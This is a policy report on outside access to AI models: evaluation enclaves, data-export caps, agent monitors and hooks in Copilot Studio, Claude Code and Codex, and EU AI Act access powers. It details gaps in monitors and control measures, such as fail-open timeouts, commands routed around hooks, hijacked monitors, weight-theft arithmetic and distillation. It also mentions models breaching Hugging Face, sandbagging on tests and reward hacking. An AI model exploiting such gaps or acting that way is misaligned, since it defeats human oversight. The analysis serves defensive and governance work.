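| Asking questions and reading answers | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
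| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credentials | None |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | None |
| Configuration, such as the model's standing instructions | None | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
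| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and connections around the model | Persistence | Jailbreak | None |
| The computers that run the model | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

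Changing a model's internals has the most high risk ratings, because someone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards or hide a backdoor in it. But shallow access can also enable serious harm. Someone who can only query the model may find a reliable way around its safeguards or copy much of its ability by distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through the API. Someone who steals an evaluator's key gets the evaluator's access and may use it to prepare a deeper attack. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend security measures at every level of access and oppose blanket restrictions.

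The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They measure how much each type of access helps an attacker, not how much damage would follow, so a high rating for jailbreaks may be less alarming than a high rating for theft. The summary lists asking questions and evaluation data as the least risky types of access overall, but in the table, configuration is the only type with no high rating.

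Hurel and colleagues call for a shared vocabulary, but they change the access levels they borrow from Charnock and colleagues, moving the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2.

### How glass-box evaluation would work

Hurel and colleagues suggest several measures against theft, including secure hardware and test environments that do not let data out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, combines both in what it calls a "glass-box" design. Evaluators could observe the model's internal computations but not take the model away. The design consists of secure hardware, an interface to the model's internals, and a controlled channel for results.

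The hardware creates an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the enclave encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The developer puts its weights into the enclave, the evaluator adds a test, and even the company that runs the computer cannot read the weights or the test.

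Before sending in anything secret, both sides need to know what software is waiting for it. They find out through a process called attestation, which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe for a similar system:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
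2. As the enclave starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the operating system to the program that will run the test. It puts the fingerprints in a signed report.
3. The developer and the evaluator each work out what the fingerprints should be by building the same software from its public source code. Either can ask someone they trust to do this instead.
4. Each side also sends the enclave a new random number, which must appear in the report. This stops anyone from passing off an old report as a current one.
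5. If everything matches, each side sends its secrets over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

The second part, which the glass-box proposal calls an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, lets the evaluator request specific measurements of the model while it runs. It returns analytical signals, never the weights. For example, an evaluator might submit a probe for test awareness and get back a score for each answer. The drawback is that evaluators with a new technique may have to wait until someone adds it to the interface. Apple's Endpoint Security has a similar aim and drawback.

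The third part is a controlled channel that carries all results out and limits how much an evaluator could extract. It is needed even with a well-designed interface, because a patient evaluator could combine many harmless-looking measurements to work out secret information.

The proposal's formal contribution is a threat model, which specifies what the system has to withstand. The channel "bounds extraction risk", but some risks remain, including that of a leak. The proposal describes three ways of deploying the system that divide trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. According to the proposal, the secure hardware is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the instrumentation layer, which would give evaluators deep access.

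This protection depends on the hardware working as its manufacturer promises. Trask and colleagues explain that breaking their system's protection would normally require the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider to work together. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers of software on the chip, which are closed-source, and a flaw in any layer above them could expose the secrets. Hurel and colleagues also list side-channel attacks on the computers that run a model, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

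### Prototypes and their costs

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried out an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They used it to test GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on five rows of a public set of biology questions. The run took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on each step of the procedure, but neither had put confidential information at risk.

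Google went further in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see Google's weights, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

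The secrecy mattered to the evaluators because a developer that sees a test can train on it, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer could also train a model to behave well only on the tests the developer had seen, or to hide a dangerous ability during those tests.

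Secret code was harder to handle than secret data. Each side needs to know that the other's program will not leak its secrets, but the programs may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its program, while the enclave ensures that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A developer can therefore hide how its model combines thousands of multiplications, because the evaluator knows that multiplying numbers cannot leak the test.

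The pilot protected both sides' secrets but gave no one deep access. The evaluators received overall scores and no activations, so they learned roughly what they could have learned from black-box testing. Google also chose a small model from an older generation, and losing it would have harmed the company less than losing its best one. Because Google owned both the model and the cloud service that ran the enclave, the evaluators' secrecy depended on the chips' manufacturers not helping Google, without the extra protection of an independent cloud provider.

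A prototype from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, comes closer to the glass-box proposal. Its design, described in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), lets evaluators record and alter activations and see which parts of the model handle each piece of text. Pour Demain tested the approach with an interpretability tool from the UK's AISI on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight high-end graphics processors. Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the test could check whether the approach is feasible, but not whether a developer would trust it with private weights.

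Running the tool in an enclave took about 33% longer than running it on the same hardware without one. Encryption normally adds only 5% to 7%. It added more here because the tool copies activations out at every layer, so the main processor and the graphics processors exchange far more messages, and the system has to encrypt each one.

The tool slows the model considerably even without an enclave. In a more detailed set of timings, apparently from a different model, a task took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with the tool, and 2.17 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Looking inside the model more than tripled the time, and encryption added another 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could avoid some of this delay. They have a commercial interest because their company, Tinfoil, provided the secure platform, but the measurements suggest that speed is not what prevents developers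 from trying this approach.

### How long it would take to copy a model

The controlled channel can include a cap on how much data leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Anthropic already has such a limit, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attack. This approach assumes that the model is much larger than the results legitimate users need to export.

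Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and each evaluator's account can export five gigabytes a day.

| Arrangement | Minimum time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| One account | 200 days |
| Ten colluding accounts, each with its own limit | 20 days |
| Ten colluding accounts that share one limit | 200 days |
| One account that first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 50 days |

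These are minimum times, because they assume that the thieves can read the weights and use their whole allowance to copy them. The second row shows why the cap should cover all accounts together, or at least why the developer should know who is behind each one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that thieves who compress the weights have less to move, which is why the last row matters. The fourfold compression is only an example, and a heavily compressed copy might work less well than the original.

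The cap also restricts honest evaluators. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Exporting these activations would use 1.28 megabytes per token, so the daily allowance would run out after about 3,900 tokens, or a few pages of text. If a probe inside the enclave reduced each token's activations to a single four-byte score, the same allowance would cover more than a billion tokens. The SL5 standard recommends this kind of processing before data leaves. But an evaluator who exports only scores cannot later look for patterns that the probe was not built to detect.

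A cap on outgoing data does little against distillation, because the thief wants the model's answers, not its weights. Five gigabytes could hold roughly 800 million words of plain English, which is a lot of material for training an imitation. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that developers could set tighter caps by compressing the text, since text compresses much better than weights. That would slow the theft of weights, but the same answers would still get out. To stop distillation, a developer has to look at the questions people ask. It could limit their number, or investigate an account that asks about thousands of unrelated subjects when its owner is supposed to be testing for biological risks.

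Small secrets are even harder to protect with a cap. A working jailbreak or the key idea behind a new training method might fit in a few hundred words. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use the probabilities a model assigns to each word to work out its size and parts of its architecture. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that an attacker might gradually recover approximate weights through an API. The channel therefore has to restrict what leaves as well as how much, for example by allowing only fixed types of result or by rounding the numbers. These restrictions can also remove details an evaluator needs.

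### On-site rooms, APIs and secure hardware

Enclaves are one of three main ways to give deeper access. A developer can also invite evaluators to a secure room on its premises, or offer them an API with functions that ordinary customers do not get.

| | On-site room | Developer-hosted API | Remote secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can do | Potentially anything staff can do, including reading documents and asking questions | Whatever the API offers, which can include some grey-box and white-box methods | Run agreed tests on hidden weights, and in prototypes read and alter activations |
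| What can leak from the developer | Whatever evaluators remember or manage to copy | Answers for distillation, clues about the model's design, and anything a stolen key gives access to | Whatever the channel allows, plus anything exposed by flaws in the hardware or software |
| What the developer can learn about the tests | Probably most of it, if the tests run on its computers | The prompts, in plain text | Only what the evaluator reveals, if the hardware works as intended |
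| How evaluators know it is the real model | They can compare it with live systems and records, but depend on the developer's cooperation | They take the developer's word for it | They can verify the software, and the weights too if the developer commits to a fingerprint |

An API is the easiest kind of access to provide but the least trustworthy. The developer could send an evaluator's questions to a safer version of the model than the one customers will use, and the evaluator might never find out. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because developers often have many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues mention research showing that one leading developer privately tested 27 versions on a public ranking site and published the score of the best one.

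An on-site room allows the widest range of work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours placing evaluators inside developers' live systems, in person or with remote access like an employee's. An evaluator who notices something odd can look through the records or ask the engineer responsible, which is impossible in an enclave that returns only approved results. The room keeps the weights in the building, but evaluators will still remember what they saw. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, staff screening and separate rooms for reading documents, all of which other industries already use. These precautions take staff time, and travel could be a burden for small evaluators.

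Of the three, only secure hardware can hide the test from the developer without requiring the developer to give up the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of access protect evaluators' secrets especially badly. Hardware can also provide the best evidence about which model the evaluator is testing, but this requires an extra step. The attestation that Trask and colleagues describe covers the software in the enclave, and the developer uploads the weights afterwards, so a matching attestation report does not prove that customers will get the same weights.

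The developer could close this gap by publishing a fingerprint of the weights it submitted for testing and running its commercial service on hardware that reports the same fingerprint. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype with a similar purpose. The prototype runs an audit in an enclave and publishes the signed result in a public register, so that users can check whether the system they use has passed. Running a large commercial service this way would be a much bigger commitment than lending an evaluator an enclave for a week.

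Developers could combine the three, so that an evaluator could use an enclave for secret tests, an API for routine ones and a room for training records and internal documents. Few evaluators have that choice yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

Better hardware will not give evaluators access if a developer does not want them to have it. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, code runs only after both sides have approved it, and whoever set up the enclave can switch it off. The developer can therefore block a test even if it cannot read the evaluator's questions.

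## Outside monitors on AI agent products

Outside evaluators mostly test a model around the time of its release. A company that lets an AI agent send emails or edit files needs to check the agent every day after that, and it can connect an outside monitor to do so, much as it would install antivirus software. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all provide interfaces that let a monitor see what an agent is about to do and stop it. The monitor cannot see the model's internal computations before the action. Anthropic has begun to check those with its own monitors.

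### What a monitor receives

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building AI agents, an administrator can connect Microsoft's Defender, another company's monitor or one the customer has written. Copilot Studio contacts the monitor each time an agent is about to use a tool, for example to send an email. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the monitor receives the user's message, a description of the tool and the exact values the agent would give it. It may also receive recent chat messages, the results of earlier actions and the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool, called a "thought". The monitor then allows or blocks the action.

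In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent also puts a stranger's address in the BCC field. The monitor receives both addresses and blocks the email. The agent's "thought" reads "User wants to notify customer", which gives no hint of the second address, so a monitor that relied on it would have missed the problem. A short explanation like this contains much less information than the raw chain of thought.

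Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software. Both offer hooks, which run a program chosen by the customer at certain points in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* suggests using them to log every action and block dangerous ones. A hook can also rewrite an action before it runs, but a monitor in Copilot Studio cannot. Pangea, which sells a monitor for Copilot Studio, warns that a rule meant to alter an action there only reports the action and lets it through.

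None of the three interfaces appears to offer activations or to promise the model's full reasoning.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the model decides to delete a folder and everything in it. Anthropic's documentation shows where a hook could see or stop this:

| Stage | What an outside monitor can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
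| The programmer sends the request | The text of the request | Reject it before it reaches the model |
| The model works out what to do | Any messages the model writes to the programmer | Change how those messages look on screen, but not what the model does |
| The model proposes the deletion | The exact command | Block it, rewrite it, approve it or ask the programmer |
| Claude Code is about to ask for permission | The command again | Answer on the programmer's behalf |
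| The deletion has finished | The result | Warn the model, but not restore the folder |

The third stage matters most because the monitor has the whole command and the folder still exists. If the monitor blocks the command, Claude Code tells the model why and lets it continue. Copilot Studio is stricter and responds to a block by stopping the agent and notifying the user. Letting the model continue is more convenient because the model may find a safer way to do the job, but it may also try to delete the folder another way.

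As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* called the check before each Codex action "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex could often do the same work with a different tool. The check covered simple shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), but not all of the more complex ones, and it did not cover web searches.

Claude Code has gaps too. On Windows, a hook that watches only one of the two command shells will miss a deletion made through the other. When a programmer attaches a file to a request, its contents normally reach the model without a tool call, so the check before each action doesn't run. Anthropic calls the filter that picks out particular commands "best-effort" and recommends Claude Code's own permission system for firm rules.

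### When the monitor does not answer

A monitor that can block an action must respond before the action runs, so the platform owner must decide what happens if it doesn't. In Claude Code, if a hook crashes or takes too long, the action normally still goes on to the usual permission checks. A typo in the path to the hook's program can leave the agent unmonitored, although Claude Code displays an error. For most hooks, customers can choose to block the action if the hook fails.

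Copilot Studio gives the monitor one second to respond. If no response arrives in time, the agent proceeds as if the monitor had approved, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. Microsoft's guide for administrators, still marked as prerelease in February 2026, describes a setting that blocks the agent instead, but a note further down repeats that the agent proceeds. Pangea says the customer's setting applies. Because these accounts conflict, a customer would be wise to test what happens when the monitor is late.

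Allowing actions by default keeps customers' agents working if the monitor's servers fail, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped whole computers. The drawback is that protection can disappear without interrupting anyone's work. Blocking by default seems better suited to actions that are hard to reverse, such as deletions and payments, than to lookups. Claude Code customers can make this distinction because they can set each hook's behaviour separately.

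### Who controls the interface

Customers decide whether to connect a monitor. In Copilot Studio, they can disconnect it at any time. In Claude Code and Codex, an administrator can install hooks that ordinary users cannot turn off.

The developer decides what the interface offers. OpenAI gives hooks the location of a conversation transcript but warns that its format may change. Microsoft advises security companies to build monitors that tolerate new fields, and says that no version so far should break existing monitors. When Anthropic changed how a hook reports its decision, Claude Code continued to accept decisions reported the old way. These are reasonable practices, but the companies do not appear to promise a minimum period of support like the one the European Commission imposed on Apple.

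### The developers' own monitors

Developers can also check the changes that outside monitors make to an agent's proposed actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, which asks the user for permission less often, a reviewer on Anthropic's servers assesses the model's proposed actions. If an outside hook then rewrites a command, Claude Code can refuse to run the new version until the reviewer has seen it. This prevents a faulty hook from replacing an approved command with a harmful one. It also gives Anthropic's reviewer more control over changes than the outside monitor has, though the hook can still block commands.

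OpenAI has a monitor that reads its models' chain of thought, but it was not running when the models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, but it suggests what an outside monitor might miss without the full reasoning.

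Written reasoning may become less useful to monitors, however. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

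Anthropic's response is to inspect a model's activations. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate this internal activity into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

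1. The researchers make two copies of the model they want to study.
2. They train one copy to turn the numbers in an activation into a written description.
3. They train the other to turn the description back into numbers, without seeing the original activation.
4. The training rewards both copies when the reconstructed numbers closely match the original ones.

A good match means the description preserved much of the information in the activation, but doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the model the researchers examine. A monitor that blocked an action because of one alarming sentence would therefore make mistakes. The descriptions are more useful as a reason to investigate further, especially if the same theme keeps appearing.

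A monitor that checks an agent's actions can see a command to delete a folder even if the model writes little or nothing about it. But the monitor may not be able to tell from the command alone why the model issued it. Deleting old logs, for example, could be routine cleanup or an attempt to hide something.

### Whether outsiders could run an equivalent

Outsiders can already read the activations of models whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with finished autoencoders for popular open models. A company that runs an open model on its own computers could let a security vendor read the activations without asking the model's developer.

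Some outside companies also have the expertise to monitor AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. Goodfire says the probes are suitable for real-time use at large scale, but it sells interpretability products and so has an interest in that conclusion.

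For a closed model, the main obstacle is access. A probe needs the model's activations, and a natural language autoencoder starts from copies of the model, so an outsider would need Claude's weights or Anthropic's help to build one for Claude. The developer could host the outsider's monitor on its servers and return only a score or a warning. This resembles the glass-box design for evaluators, but a live monitor would have to work much faster. Copilot Studio's one-second limit would leave little time for an autoencoder to produce a description, though a simple probe might finish in time.

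The developer could more easily share warnings from its own monitor. An outside product could combine these with its own data about the customer, such as which files are confidential. But the product would then depend on the developer to decide what deserved a warning, and would lose much of the independence that makes an outside monitor worth having.

### What parity would mean

Parity could mean giving outside monitors the same access as the platform owner's security products, or the deeper access the owner keeps for its own staff. The dispute over Windows Vista involved the same ambiguity.

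Equal access for outside monitors and the platform owner's security products is a modest demand, and Copilot Studio seems close to meeting it. Microsoft's instructions for connecting Defender use the same external threat detection setting that outside vendors use. Access may still not be fully equal, because *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, a guide from outside Microsoft, lists a native Defender route separately from the route for outside vendors.

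Giving outside monitors the same access as the developer's internal monitors would be a much bigger step. Anthropic's production monitors use the model's internal activity, so an outside monitor for Claude Code would need some way to use activations from the customer's sessions. Anthropic could limit this to customers who agreed to it, so that a vendor never saw anyone else's conversations. Even then, the vendor's results might reveal what Anthropic's detectors look for, which would help someone trying to avoid them.

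Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They could check whether Anthropic's monitors work, but a customer's security vendor still could not run its own monitors.

The case for full parity is weaker for monitors than for evaluators. An evaluator has to judge the model itself, possibly against the developer's interests. A customer's monitor mainly has to prevent harmful actions in one business, which it can often do by checking the agent's actions and limiting what it can reach. The monitor's case would be stronger if activation monitors became reliable and developers used them to catch problems that no check on actions could.

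### Competition with the platform owner

Microsoft runs Copilot Studio and also sells Defender, which it says checks each action before an agent carries it out (Microsoft, 2026). *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* describes a rival product from Palo Alto Networks that works through Microsoft's interface. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, calls the interface open and expects that any other security company could use it.

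Microsoft keeps some advantages even with an open interface. Copilot Studio records agents' activity in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, and a growing number of incidents appear in Defender. Customers who already use those products may find it easier to stay with Microsoft. Microsoft also sets the time limit and decides which information to send, so it could design both around Defender's needs. Kaspersky complained about this kind of advantage in Windows 10.

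Anthropic's position differs a little because it builds its reviewer into Claude Code. Customers may see less reason to pay for an outside monitor if the agent already comes with a reviewer, whether or not Anthropic intends to exclude anybody.

The companies' documentation and the vendors' product pages mention no complaint or regulatory action over these interfaces. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since companies seldom disclose disputes in such material. A complainant would probably have to rely on ordinary competition law, because neither Microsoft's 2009 undertaking nor Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act covers these products.

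### Standing access as a target

A monitor needs access for as long as the agent is in use, unlike an evaluator, whose access should end with the test. Anyone who hijacks the monitor gains its access, often at many customers at once.

The SolarWinds attack is a well-documented example from ordinary computing. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence added malicious code to updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller number of organisations, including nine US federal agencies. Customers had given Orion broad access so that it could watch their systems, although it was not strictly a security product. They had also followed normal security advice by installing updates from a supplier they trusted.

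The harm a hijacked AI monitor could do depends on its interface. In Copilot Studio, it could read the messages and results sent to it, approve harmful actions or block legitimate ones, but it could not start an action through the interface. A hook in Claude Code can be more dangerous because it can rewrite the agent's commands and may run as a program on the customer's computer, with access to much of what the agent can use.

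As a partial safeguard, Codex requires the user to review and trust the exact definition of a new or changed hook before running it. Hooks that an administrator installs skip this step because Codex treats them as trusted by policy. The customer's own systems also have to distribute and update the programs these hooks run, so someone at the customer needs to check each update. As with Kaspersky's daily instructions, approving a tool once offers little protection against what its maker or a hijacker sends later.

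A customer can also avoid running the vendor's program. Claude Code can send a description of each action to an outside web service and wait for its decision, as Copilot Studio does. A hijacked service would still see sensitive information, but it would not have a program running on the customer's machine.

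## EU law on access to AI models

Outside evaluators and monitors mostly get only the access that AI developers agree to give them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to an AI model and fine a developer that refuses. In 2004, it tried to make Microsoft admit an outside inspector, but a court ruled that no law gave it that power.

### The Microsoft monitoring trustee

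The Commission's 2004 decision ordered Microsoft to share interoperability information with its rivals and to propose an independent expert as a monitoring trustee, who would check that it complied. The trustee would have access to Microsoft's employees, premises and documents, and to the source code of the relevant products. The trustee could use that access independently of the Commission, and Microsoft would pay all the costs.

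On 17 September 2007, in Case T-201/04, the EU's Court of First Instance upheld most of the decision but annulled the provisions on the trustee, which had "no legal basis in Community law", according to the court's press release (Court of First Instance, 2007). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Court of First Instance* reports that the trustee would have done more than report on Microsoft's behaviour, and that the Commission, as the authority responsible for enforcing competition law, could not delegate its powers to an independent third party. The Commission also could not make Microsoft pay for the trustee. SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* notes that the fine did not change.

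The court objected to the Commission's lack of legal power, not to outside scrutiny itself. Its reasoning seems to leave room for an expert who assists the Commission while the Commission exercises its own powers. Legislation could create the independent access that would have made the trustee so useful, but the Commission could not create it by its own decision.

### When the Commission may evaluate a model

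The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the Commission a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different kinds of task. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate one in two situations:

- It wants to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, and the information it has already requested is insufficient.
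- It wants to investigate systemic risks from one of the most advanced models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, public safety or people's rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel's independent experts can issue an alert by simple majority if they give reasons and relevant facts. In both situations the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

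The second situation gives the Commission more freedom, because it doesn't have to suspect the developer of breaking any rule.

### What access it may request

Under Article 92, the European Commission may request access through an API or by other suitable technical means, including source code. In July 2026, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that this access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with it. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

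The Commission's access may include everything the developer's employees have, and is "not limited to" that. This goes further than access parity, because the Commission could request activations that the developer's staff never examine if it needed them for its evaluation.

The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This would stop the developer from seeing secret tests and training its models on them. But logs also help to catch accidents. Anthropic found its 2026 incidents by searching the records of past test runs, so evaluators who work without the developer's logs need to keep good logs of their own.

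### Who does the work, and who pays

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can recruit them through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use an EU procurement procedure.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Those contracts could count against the most experienced evaluators. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier labs, and OpenAI makes its evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission treated them strictly, it would have few experienced people to choose from.

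These arrangements avoid the problems that sank the Microsoft trustee:

| | Monitoring trustee (2004) | Expert under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None, according to the court | An express power in the AI Act |
| Who uses the power to demand access | The trustee, independently of the Commission | The Commission, for an expert who works on its behalf |
| What the access covers | Documents, staff, premises and source code | The model, including its source code, weights and hosting computers |
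| Who pays the expert | Microsoft | Neither Article 92 nor the regulation charges the developer |

The expert has less freedom than the trustee would have had, because the Commission decides what to request. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions entering the developer's premises or questioning its staff, although an evaluator often needs to ask an engineer why a model behaved oddly. Article 92 provides for evaluations, not a permanent monitor, but the regulation allows for developers to send the Commission information in real time, on terms the Commission sets.

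### Safeguards for the developer

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.

Experts must keep the developer's secrets, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. METR's near-misses in 2026 show why these safeguards matter. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

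Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can also see the evidence. Some of it may contain other companies' secrets, so the Commission normally shows the unredacted files only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not share the contents with the developer.

### Fines and other measures

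The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Before then, EU bodies depended on developers to offer access voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

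Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers can be fined for refusing access even if the model turns out to be safe.

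A large developer may worry more about losing sales. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), mentions restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. Under the July regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act.

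The Commission's main constraint may be staff. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect. Outside experts can help with the testing, but officials still have to decide what to request and defend those decisions in court.

### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

Article 92 of the AI Act does not give outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research a right of their own to test a model. The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, entitles outside companies themselves to interoperability. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them but does not expressly require an outsider to take part, a requirement that comes instead from a voluntary code.

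*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on safety and security. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

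Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must fully assess the model's systemic risks. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, qualified independent evaluators must test the model as part of that assessment, with two exceptions.

A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exemption suits minor updates and should rarely cover a company's most capable new model, although the developer makes the comparison itself and reports its reasons to the AI Office.

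The other exception applies if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Since the developer also judges who is qualified, it could avoid outside testing by making a half-hearted search.

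### What access the Code promises

Appendix 3.4 covers both the developer's own evaluation teams and, through Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators. Each must receive:

- adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions, training data and earlier test results;
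- enough time, for which at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases; and
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

The developer may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's tests and results without permission. In return, evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information.

This doesn't guarantee access parity, even though the same standard of adequacy applies to insiders and outsiders. A developer could argue that activations are appropriate for its own staff but unnecessary for an outsider running a different test.

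For testing after release, the Code also requires a signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chain of thought of both where it exists. The Code does not add "as appropriate" here, so an evaluator has a firmer basis for requesting the chain of thought after release than before it. The list does not include activations. An exception for similarly safe models also applies.

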